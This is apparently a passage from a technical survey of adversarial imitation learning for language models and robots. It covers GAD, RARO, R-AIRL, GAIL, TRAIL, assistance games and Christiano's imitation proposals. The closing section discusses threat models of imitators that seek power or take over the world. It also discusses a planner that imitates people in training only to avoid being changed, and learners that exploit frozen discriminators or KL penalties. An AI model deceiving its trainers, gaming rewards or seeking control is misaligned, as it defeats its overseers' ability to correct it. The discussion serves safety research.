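SPIN did no better than supervised fine-tuning, while SPIF scored between 0.7 and 1.8 points higher than fine-tuning. SPIF's training was also much steadier. The size of its gradients stayed between roughly 10 and 100, while SPIN's started near 10,000 and collapsed to about 0.0001. The tests measure imitation only indirectly, since none of them compares the model's responses with the demonstrations.

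### Imitating a stronger model from its text

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The most direct methods compare the two models' probabilities word by word, but the owner of a commercial model may let customers see only its text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to this case and calls the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Ma and colleagues' experiments with a pool of old answers used the same kind of set-up.

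The discriminator begins as a copy of the learner, with an extra layer that turns its reading of a response into a score $s$. For an expert response $y_E$ and a learner's response $y$ to the same prompt, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(x, y_E) - s(x, y)\bigr).$$

The learner generates eight responses to each prompt and learns from their scores with GRPO, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Before the game starts, the learner is given one pass of supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator is trained on the learner's responses.

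The expert was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real users of chatbots. GPT-4o then scored each learner on 500 further prompts.

| Learner | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, supervised fine-tuning barely helped the 14B model and sometimes made it worse, while GAD improved it on all three. Human judges also favoured GAD, which won more than half of its comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

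There is some reason to doubt the largest learner's lead over its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The learner's responses averaged 439 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the learner before training. GPT-4o scored the responses under instructions to consider their level of detail, which may favour longer ones. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to decide which version of each model to report. The difference in length between the learner's and teacher's responses shows that the learner had not matched its teacher, so the game had not reached its equilibrium.

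The discriminator has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues trained one in advance and froze it, the learner was exploiting a weakness in it within about 300 updates and began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen in thousands of updates when the discriminator trained alongside the learner. The two players also have to start out evenly matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B learner scored 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning, and a discriminator larger than the learner did not help.

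### A critic that reasons and can declare a tie

A quick score may be enough to judge a chat response, but checking a mathematical answer can take as much work as solving the problem. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore propose RARO, a method in which the discriminator writes out its reasoning before it decides. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

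RARO trains models that write out a chain of reasoning $z$ before their answer $a$ to a question $q$. The demonstrations contain only answers, and this makes maximum likelihood impractical. The probability of an answer is

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q),$$

a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by giving the reward parameters $\phi$ and assuming that the learner always plays its best policy for that reward, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving its starting point. The likelihood of the expert's answers then rises fastest in the direction

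$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\bigl[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(a,q)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\bigl[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(a,q)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

This raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the learner's, as dual ascent did for occupancy measures. Training no longer requires a sum over chains of reasoning, because the learner only has to produce samples.

In the simplest version, the discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, takes one answer and classifies it as the expert's or the learner's. As the learner improves, the two become harder to distinguish, and the critic's accuracy falls to chance. RARO instead gives the critic both answers to the same question, unlabeled, and allows it to output a tie. The payoffs for the mathematical task are as follows.

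| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Ties reduce noise in the learner's reward. If two answers are equally good and the critic guesses, the learner earns 1 or 0 at random, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever answers earned 1. A tie gives every such answer the same reward of 0.6. The payoffs for a tie add up to 1.15 instead of 1, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, and both players do better on average with a tie than with a random guess.

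One language model serves as both learner and critic, and each update trains it in both roles. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all the learner's earlier answers.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematical problems, whose reference answers served as demonstrations. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the new poems by comparing each with the original. The learners were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

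| Method | Countdown, % correct | DeepMath, % correct | Poetry, % wins over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Up to three rounds of DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

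The verifier in the last row is a program that checks each answer, and no one can write such a program for poetry. RARO came close to the results of training with the verifier on Countdown and achieved about 60% of the possible improvement on DeepMath. The DPO method in the table is similar to SPIN because it treats the expert's answer as better than the model's own in every pair. Its score on Countdown fell with each round, from 40.4% to 32.5% and then to 32.2%.

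The Countdown learner also learned to search, although no demonstration showed it how. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6 and a target of 24, it tried 19 expressions that failed before finding $48/(19-(11+6))$. Along the way, it tried one expression three times and wrongly described 36 as "too low". Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096, whereas the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7% throughout.

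Cai and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Version | % correct |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9 |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored 35.7 here, so removing either of the last two parts eliminated the whole benefit. Without reasoning, the critic returned a tie every time, which gave the learner no training signal. Without the store, the learner cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The critic's reward began to fluctuate after about 300 updates, and it eventually returned only ties too. The first two differences are less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The exact payoffs for a tie made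 little difference.

Each RARO update took 15% to 32% longer than an update with a verifier, and RARO needed more updates because the critic must first learn to judge answers. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic kept oscillating, although the poems improved overall. In that task, the critic earned only 0.5 for declaring a tie, no more than it would earn on average by guessing.

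### Detecting the author instead of the quality

A discriminator is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's responses, so quality is a useful clue only where the two differ in quality. Suppose that every demonstration opens with a one-line summary and the learner's responses never do. A discriminator can then classify every response correctly by checking for the summary, and further training gives it little more to learn. It gives all the learner's responses about the same score, whether or not they are correct, so the scores don't show which ones reinforcement learning should strengthen.

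In the ideal game this problem is temporary. Once the learner starts adding summaries, the discriminator has to find another difference, and at equilibrium the learner matches the expert in everything, including correctness. But a small model may be unable to match a large one in everything, and style is usually easier to imitate than a proof.

Something like this may have happened when Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried GAD on competition mathematics. The learner was Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, and the expert was GPT-5.2. GAD raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest, from 24.2% to 27.5%. When the reward was instead GPT-5.2's mark for each response, accuracy reached 62.5%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator told the two models apart so easily that its scores hardly varied between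 responses, though they did not test this directly.

RARO's critic has less opportunity to take this shortcut in mathematics, because it sees the answers but not the reasoning, and a bare answer has little style compared with a poem. One sign of this difference came when Cai and colleagues had the 7B model write 16 responses and let the trained critic choose the best in a knockout tournament. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.5% to 68.4%, but the poems' win rate stayed at 25.0%. The critic could recognise a better solution, but apparently not a poem that GPT-5 would prefer. Cai and colleagues also found that the critic's preferences could change greatly during training, and they could not extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

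*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, tackles the shortcut by changing the labels. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator on written solutions as follows:

1. Label the expert's solutions as good.
2. Label a learner's solution as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and as bad otherwise.
3. Copy the expert's solutions, introduce errors such as a flipped sign or an altered number, and label the copies as bad.

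Both classes now contain text in both styles, so style no longer reveals the label. The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model learning from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the probability that the reward ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Labels | Learner's accuracy | Correct ranked above incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert good, learner bad | 31% | 62% |
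| Agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 77% |
| Agreement, plus corrupted solutions | 56% | 85% |

The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54 across these versions, while its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Most of the gain in the learner's accuracy came from the second step. The third step mainly made the reward better at choosing among finished solutions.

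With larger models and two more question sets, on medicine and general science, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. That count uses the best of three versions of R-AIRL, which differ in how many tokens receive their own score. Scoring only the end of each solution usually worked best. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% this way but only 38.4% when R-AIRL scored every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

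Scoring every token is more useful for finding mistakes. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the largest drop in reward was within one token of the error in up to 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the inserted errors were the same kinds as those in training, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

R-AIRL is presented as needing no verifier, but comparing a final answer with the expert's is much like verifying it when the expert is right. A reward based only on whether the answer was correct did better in all nine cases. The remedy also depends on questions having a definite answer, and two good poems on the same subject have no final answer to compare.

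In Hong and colleagues' method, the expert model scores responses without knowing who wrote them. For each prompt, it first compares four of its own responses with eight of the learner's and writes between 4 and 12 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5. It then checks each of the learner's responses against every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. One problem asked whether 2024 can divide $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$. It cannot, because $n(n+1)(n+2)$ is always even, which makes the whole expression odd. A response that found this factorisation but missed the final argument scored 0.77, while one that invented a derivation of the answer 337 scored 0.23. When the judge gave a single overall mark instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

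This method reached 65.0% on the 2024 AIME, 2.5 points more than when the same judge gave overall marks. Most of the improvement over GAD therefore came from using GPT-5.2 as a judge, which requires the expert to do more than provide demonstrations. Hiding the author also helped, since accuracy fell to 61.8% when the judge knew who wrote each response. Criteria written without any expert response reached 62.3%, but those based on a single expert response reached only 47.1%. Hong and colleagues warn that criteria based on a single expert response can penalise valid solutions that take a different route, which would be another form of the authorship problem.

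### Demonstrations, comparisons and when a learned reward helps

In preference training, each example contains a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which is better, often made by a person. The game also trains its discriminator on pairs, but it makes them automatically by pairing a demonstration with one of the learner's responses and always labelling the demonstration as better. Making new pairs takes only computing time, so they can be updated as the learner changes. But the label can be wrong because, as Li and colleagues point out, some demonstrations are no better than the model's own responses. The reward then overfits to a meaningless difference. A person comparing the two could mark the learner's response as better, but the game's fixed labels don't allow this.

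Training on demonstrations can still work well. In the original SPIN experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model started from supervised fine-tuning and then played the game on prompts and responses from the same data. After one round it performed about as well as a model trained by DPO on 62,000 new comparisons, and after two rounds it did better on most tests.

A reward learned from examples cannot contain information that the examples lack. For either kind of data, it is therefore not obvious why learning a reward should work better than training the policy on the examples directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) attributes the benefit in preference training to cases where recognising a good response is easier than producing one. In those cases, a simple reward can be learned from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some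 simple reward, instead of among all policies. Joshi and colleagues rely on a similar asymmetry in their case for small reward classes, where maximum likelihood can fail.

RARO's results allow a rough check of this explanation, since a Countdown answer is much easier to check than to find, while checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement on Countdown and 55% on DeepMath. Supervised fine-tuning, which learns no reward, achieved 69% and 29%. The game therefore added about a quarter of the verifier's improvement on both tasks, so its advantage was no larger where checking was easy.

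## Learning human preferences without writing a reward function

Most people could no more write down everything they value than Abbeel and Ng could write a reward function for driving. The game offers a way to act on such preferences anyway, because the learner never has to know the reward. The argument for using it like this has five premises:

1. The reward class contains what the person values, or something close to it.
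2. The person's demonstrations do well by that standard, so they are worth matching.
3. The learner is able to match them.
4. Training comes close to solving the game, given enough demonstrations and practice.
5. The learner goes on to work in situations like those in which it practised.

If all five hold, the learner does about as well as the person by a standard that the person never stated.

Errors in the reward class, in the learner's abilities and in training each add a term to the imitation gap. Suppose that some reward in the class differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon_R$ for any state and action. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the smallest worst-case gap that any policy open to the learner can achieve, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the amount by which training misses it. Then

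$$V_{R^*}(\pi_E) - V_{R^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_T.$$

The bound has a factor of 2 because the approximate reward can be too high for the learner and too low for the expert at the same time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the reward can widen the gap by as much as 0.2. The bound does not depend on the quality of the demonstrations, so it also holds for a bad demonstrator, but then it guarantees very little. The learner's and expert's values are both defined for the environment where the learner practised, so the bound applies only there.

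### Rewards that depend on irrelevant details

The easiest way to ensure that the reward class contains what people value is to make it very large, as GAIL does by using a neural network. A large class does no harm if the learner matches the expert in everything, because the learner then also matches the expert in what people value. But it also contains rewards that depend on things the learner cannot control.

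Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that GAIL can fail when its discriminator relies on details irrelevant to the task. A simulated robot arm had to lift a red block, using camera images. GAIL learned to do this reasonably well from 100 demonstrations that people gave by remote control, but it failed when the team added a blue block and a green block that weren't part of the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. Because the learner's blocks started in other places, the discriminator could classify every image correctly without using any information about the arm's movements.

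A perfect classifier gives $D = 0$ for everything the learner does, so GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is 0 whether the arm lifts the red block or misses it.

Two further tests support this diagnosis. The same method did much better when the team started the learner's practice episodes from the demonstrated block arrangements, so that the discriminator could no longer identify the learner by block positions. The team also recorded 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored the demonstrations it had trained on near 1 but the new ones below one half, so it was classifying human behaviour as the learner's.

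The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first the discriminator can distinguish clumsy lifting from skilled lifting, but once the learner lifts well, only irrelevant differences remain. Żołna and colleagues therefore ended practice episodes early when the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This kept success rarer in the learner's data than in the expert's, so the discriminator could still use success to identify the expert.

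Their main remedy, TRAIL, also gives the discriminator images that it should be unable to classify. These are the first ten frames of each episode, in which neither the expert nor the learner has done anything yet. The discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E, s_A) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A),$$

where $G$ is the usual classification score, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are images from the expert and the learner, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ are early frames from each. Whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance on the early frames, the second term pushes it to unlearn whatever it was using. The table gives approximate scores out of 200, one point for each step on which the block was up.

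| Task | GAIL with shortened episodes | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | 165 | 155 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | 30 | 180 |

Both methods also trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images. Without these distortions, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell to about 10, so the early frames alone were not enough. With the distortions, TRAIL reached the human level on lifting, two stacking tasks and inserting a block. Reinforcement learning with the true reward solved only the lifting task, probably because that reward is zero until the task is done, whereas a discriminator gives some feedback at every step.

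Żołna and colleagues conclude that TRAIL needs no knowledge of which false associations might arise, but someone still has to decide that nothing in the first ten frames matters. A discriminator that has learned to ignore the position of a blue block may also ignore the robot arm knocking it off the table, which the robot's owner might object to. Excluding irrelevant rewards from the class therefore requires a judgement about what people care about, though this is much easier than writing the whole reward.

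*SeMAIL* (2023) relies on a similar judgement, modelling a robot's body separately from the scenery. In one test, different videos played behind the expert and the learner. An older method's discriminator scored the learner near 0, while SeMAIL's scored it close to one half. The same difficulty arises with language models when a discriminator recognises an author's style.

### Inputs that predict an action without causing it

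Irrelevant details can also mislead behavioural cloning, where they affect the policy directly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking about as well as a pedestrian in the road does, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. It then never starts to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

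They found the same pattern in an earlier team's results from a video game with realistic streets. Two networks had the same architecture, but one also received the car's recent positions. That network predicted the expert's actions better in recordings held back from training, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The game partly protects against this problem because the learner practises. A learner that waits for the light will run into pedestrians, which a discriminator can easily distinguish from the expert's behaviour. De Haan and colleagues tested this on the one-legged robot Hopper by adding the previous action to the state, which misleads cloning in the same way as the light. GAIL learned about equally well with and without the extra information, but it needed around 1,500 episodes, while the team's own method needed only tens.

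That method trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tests different subsets to see which work. Hopper's 14 inputs have 16,384 subsets, so the method estimates the usefulness of each input separately instead of testing every subset. But it requires either the true reward for each episode or answers from the expert, and GAIL requires neither. On three Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance, perhaps because it learned from images. The evidence that the game prevents causal confusion therefore comes from one simulated robot.

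Practice only corrects errors that show up during practice. Suppose the learner starts braking when a pedestrian is close and, while the brake light is on, keeps braking until no pedestrian is in sight. It may drive normally until it is in a car whose brake light is stuck on, where it will brake for every pedestrian in sight, however far away. The assumption that use resembles training has to cover faults like this, which the demonstrator may never have encountered.

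Researchers still treat causal confusion as a common problem. *GABRIL* (2025) reduces it in cloned policies by recording where people look while they demonstrate. Rewards learned from comparisons can have the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after many comparisons. In those experiments, people who were trying to teach gave more informative demonstrations, but the confusion remained.

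### When the demonstrator is trying to teach

So far, the demonstrator has been someone doing a task while a machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises two objections to this arrangement. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because an efficient demonstration doesn't show where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot has been left on the heat.

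In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answers the first objection by suggesting that the person operate the machine by remote control, as people did in the block-lifting experiments. The demonstrations then show what the person wants the machine to do. Answering the second objection requires a different game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later papers usually call an assistance game. The person knows a reward parameter $\theta$ and the robot does not, but both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and on both of their actions.

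| | Game between policy and reward | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Learner and reward player | Person and robot |
| Payoffs | Opposed | Identical |
| Human behaviour | Fixed data | Chosen with the robot in mind |
| Unknown reward | Least favourable one in the class | Average over the robot's beliefs |

In the main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

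Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 1, but the robot infers that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the person's own items by 0.02 and increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

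Making two paperclips yields a total reward of $92\theta$, making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore best when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot could choose one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly one half, and would then be indifferent among the three options. This proves that even when a robot expects expert behaviour, the best demonstration is not always what an expert would do alone.

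The team also tested the idea in a grid where several places could carry a reward. An expert who knew the rewards went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. The teaching demonstration was the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with reward $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much teaching matters. In one case this path visited both of the places with high rewards. Over 500 random rewards, the robot did better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. A program generated both kinds, so the experiment does not show whether people would teach this well.

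A robot can learn from a teaching demonstration that it shouldn't copy. In the grid, the robot inferred a reward from the detour and then acted on that reward. A learner in the game between policy and reward would have matched the detour itself, including the time spent at the second-best place. The assumption that demonstrations are worth matching therefore fails for some of the most helpful demonstrators, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to give demonstrations like this.

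Assistance games still require a model of how people turn preferences into actions, so they face the problem of irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. In the grid experiment, the robot did best when it expected a moderately unreliable demonstrator. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions would have led to the same path. The person also has to keep track of the robot's beliefs. In the formulation of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best action generally depends on those beliefs as well as on the state.

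Computation was another obstacle for a long time. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grids with about ten possible rewards or fewer. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible rewards, which is closer to the variety of real people's goals.

### When the learner cannot do it the human way

The assumption that the learner can match the demonstrations may be the hardest to meet, because machines and people are good at different things. Christiano gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a person who stacks them in 3 seconds on 95% of trials. On the other 5%, the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Under many measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

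GAIL's classifier gives the same result if each trial counts as one action. The person never stacks slowly, so $D$ and the reward are both 0 for slow stacking. The person sometimes fails, so the reward for failing is at least 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the person's behavior is 1.19 for a robot that always fails and 1.39, the maximum, for one that always stacks slowly.

A smaller reward class avoids this result. Suppose the only feature is whether the blocks end up stacked, and the designer has said that stacking is good. In Syed and Schapire's game, the robot stacks slowly every time and beats the person by 0.05. But if the designer adds a feature for speed, the robot can no longer do as well as the person on both. Suppose speed falls from 1 for an instant trial to 0 for a 10-second trial, and a failure takes 3 seconds. The robot's best strategy is then to stack the blocks on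 56% of trials and knock them over on the rest, which gives a game value of −0.39. Syed and Schapire's proof that the value is never negative assumes that the learner can do anything the expert can.

In an earlier post on Arbital, Christiano described a similar failure in Abbeel and Ng's method. In his example, Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the learner, and Eva is the classifier that tells them apart. Hugh plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which Arthur cannot learn to do. Eva may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. If Arthur trains to collect stars, he may end up with very few points, even though he could have scored as highly as Hugh.

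This is a danger only for people who keep just the latest policy. Suppose Hugh averages 0.2 for stars and 0.8 for points. Once Arthur's mixture matches the points, the projection algorithm's weights are 0.2 for stars and 0 for points. Every policy is equally good under that reward because none collects a star, so the next policy may average anything for points. The mixture closest to Hugh still averages 0.8 for points.

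Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for Hugh to change his behaviour too. Each round goes as follows:

1. Hugh performs the task. He always has to succeed, but within that limit he tries to look like Arthur.
2. Arthur produces behaviour that is meant to look like Hugh's.
3. Eva guesses which is which. If she is right, she earns 1 and Arthur loses 1, and if she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

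In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars. With the blocks, he would slow down to 10 seconds, and Arthur could then match him by stacking them properly.

Christiano describes what this method can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, defined relative to Eva. The intersection can achieve a task unless Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving it into two sets, one with no way that Hugh can learn and the other with no way that Arthur can learn. If Hugh could not stack the blocks slowly, Eva could divide the successful trials into slow and quick ones, and the intersection would be unable to stack blocks even though Hugh and Arthur can each do it alone. Similarly, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their intersection cannot move.

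The definition assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. If she can, then whenever Arthur fails she can tell him from Hugh, so his failure is at least detectable. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of Sudoku. If people always solve the puzzles and the imitator cannot, a distinguisher only has to check the solutions.

Hugh also has to understand which features distinguish him from Arthur. He can read the weights of a linear classifier, but with a neural network he would need explanations of its judgements or have to learn by trial and error. He may also need a machine's help to move the way Arthur does. Christiano notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose demonstrations their systems can imitate.

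### Doing better than the demonstrator

In the game between policy and reward, the learner can outperform the expert. In Syed and Schapire's version, the learner in the driving example beat the expert by 1/13 per step. The extra performance came from the designer's knowledge of which features are good, not from the demonstrations. Christiano's claim on Arbital that Abbeel and Ng's framework "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert" is true of exact matching, but not of the game in general.

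TRAIL's learner also lifted the red block more successfully than the people it learned from, even with the extra blocks present. No one had given it the sign of any feature. It probably surpassed them because the team ended practice episodes early, which kept success rarer in the learner's data than in the demonstrations. The discriminator therefore kept rewarding success after the learner had caught up, as if the team had specified that more success was always better.

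Christiano does not think imitation has to stop at the human level, because the demonstrators can use AI systems. One system could handle basic motions while a person decides how to combine them, and a second system could learn to imitate the two together. In the video game, Hugh might tell an avatar to move to a given point. Christiano suspects that this approach could make full use of whatever AI abilities exist, but calls it an open question. Such demonstrations are worth matching only if the assisting system is also reliable, since the learner will copy its faults along with the person's.

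### Whether a machine that imitates people is safe

Imitation appeals to people who worry about powerful AI because it seems to limit what a machine will do. Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that, so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. But this guarantee depends on an exact match. Without one, the best available imitation can be something nobody wants, like the robot that always knocks the blocks over when the person it imitates hardly ever does.

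David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a different worry, about an imitator that is good but imperfect. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions will probably learn to plan as well, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model infers a planner with no such limit. That planner might seek power as a means to its goal when the person would not. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is. He allows that the mistakes might be harmless and designers might restrict a model so that it cannot plan.

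Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a machine that took control and allowed extinction would be imitating them very poorly.

They reject Krueger's argument because the unlimited planner does not fit the data. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working hard, but that is easy to distinguish from seizing the world's resources to make the paper perfect. A model could assume human planning in most situations and unlimited planning in a few, but that would be a needlessly complicated account of the data. If a small change turned a wrong model into a better one, training would probably make that change. This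 reply applies mainly to the end of training. A half-trained network might have learned to plan before it had learned the limits of human planning.

Cohen and Hutter restrict their claim to supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning. They contrast it sharply with reinforcement learning over long periods, where training aims at competence instead of resemblance to people. GAIL has features of both, since it aims at resemblance but uses reinforcement learning to achieve it.

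If training solves the game exactly, the basic argument still applies. The learner then does everything as often as the person does, regardless of how it learned to. Cohen and Hutter describe the target of imitation as being indistinguishable from humans, which is precisely what a discriminator tests for.

A near-solution is less reassuring. Suppose a learner behaves exactly like the person 99% of the time and does something no person would do the other 1%. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the person's behaviour is about 0.007, out of a possible 1.386, whether that 1% is a strange pause or a catastrophe. GAIL's best discriminator gives either lapse a reward of 0, because it measures how unlike a person the behaviour is, not how bad. Supervised learning is hardly stricter, since the same lapse raises its average log loss by only 0.010.

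The two methods differ more in how they find behaviour. A supervised learner learns only from examples of what people did. A reinforcement learner tries things out and repeats whatever scores well, including behaviour that the discriminator has mistaken for human. Chi and colleagues' learner did something similar once they froze its discriminator. Training the discriminator alongside the learner corrects such errors, but only after the learner has acted on them. That is acceptable for a simulated arm but much less so for behaviour that would do serious harm the first time it occurred.

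Some of Cohen and Hutter's other replies also depend on supervised learning. They reject the argument that part of an imitator might seek control over the outside world to make better predictions. They answer that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computer before the prediction is finished, so it has no reason to model such effects. But a robot trained with GAIL affects the world at every step, and its later rewards depend on the results. Cohen and Hutter also reject the argument that a network might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Their first objection is that the original examples of this concerned reinforcement learners, which does not cover GAIL because it trains its policy by reinforcement learning. Their second is that training would gradually erase a planner that only approved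 another part's imitation of people, though they say this depends on how the network is built.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had already studied a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their agent maximises an imperfect reward but incurs a KL penalty for departing from a model of human behaviour. RARO's learner has the same kind of penalty. The penalty can fail because a careful model cannot rule out much in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose people would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has never seen the situation. An agent that is certain to take the action incurs a one-time penalty of $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. If the action brings in enough reward afterwards, the penalty will not prevent it.

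They proved a general version of this for an idealised model that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on simple ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence stays within a limit. That limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the goal, the event and the target reward, and not directly on the amount of human behaviour in the model's data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly. In an experiment with a real language model, reinforcement learning exploited the same weakness, with results that the team calls bad but not catastrophic.

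The theorem does not apply directly to GAIL, whose reward comes from a discriminator that keeps learning, but it undermines the idea that staying close to an imitator is enough to make a reinforcement learner safe. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, though they have no practical way to build one yet.

Christiano's version of the game also reduces the danger by pausing the system whenever a person checks one of Arthur's actions, before the action has any effect. Hugh proposes his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva compares the two. Arthur's payoff depends only on her guess, so he gains nothing from what the action would do to the world. The same is roughly true of a language model rewarded for a single written response, unless people carry out what it suggests and the results feed back into its training. A robot that practises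 over many steps lacks this protection because each action changes what the discriminator sees next.

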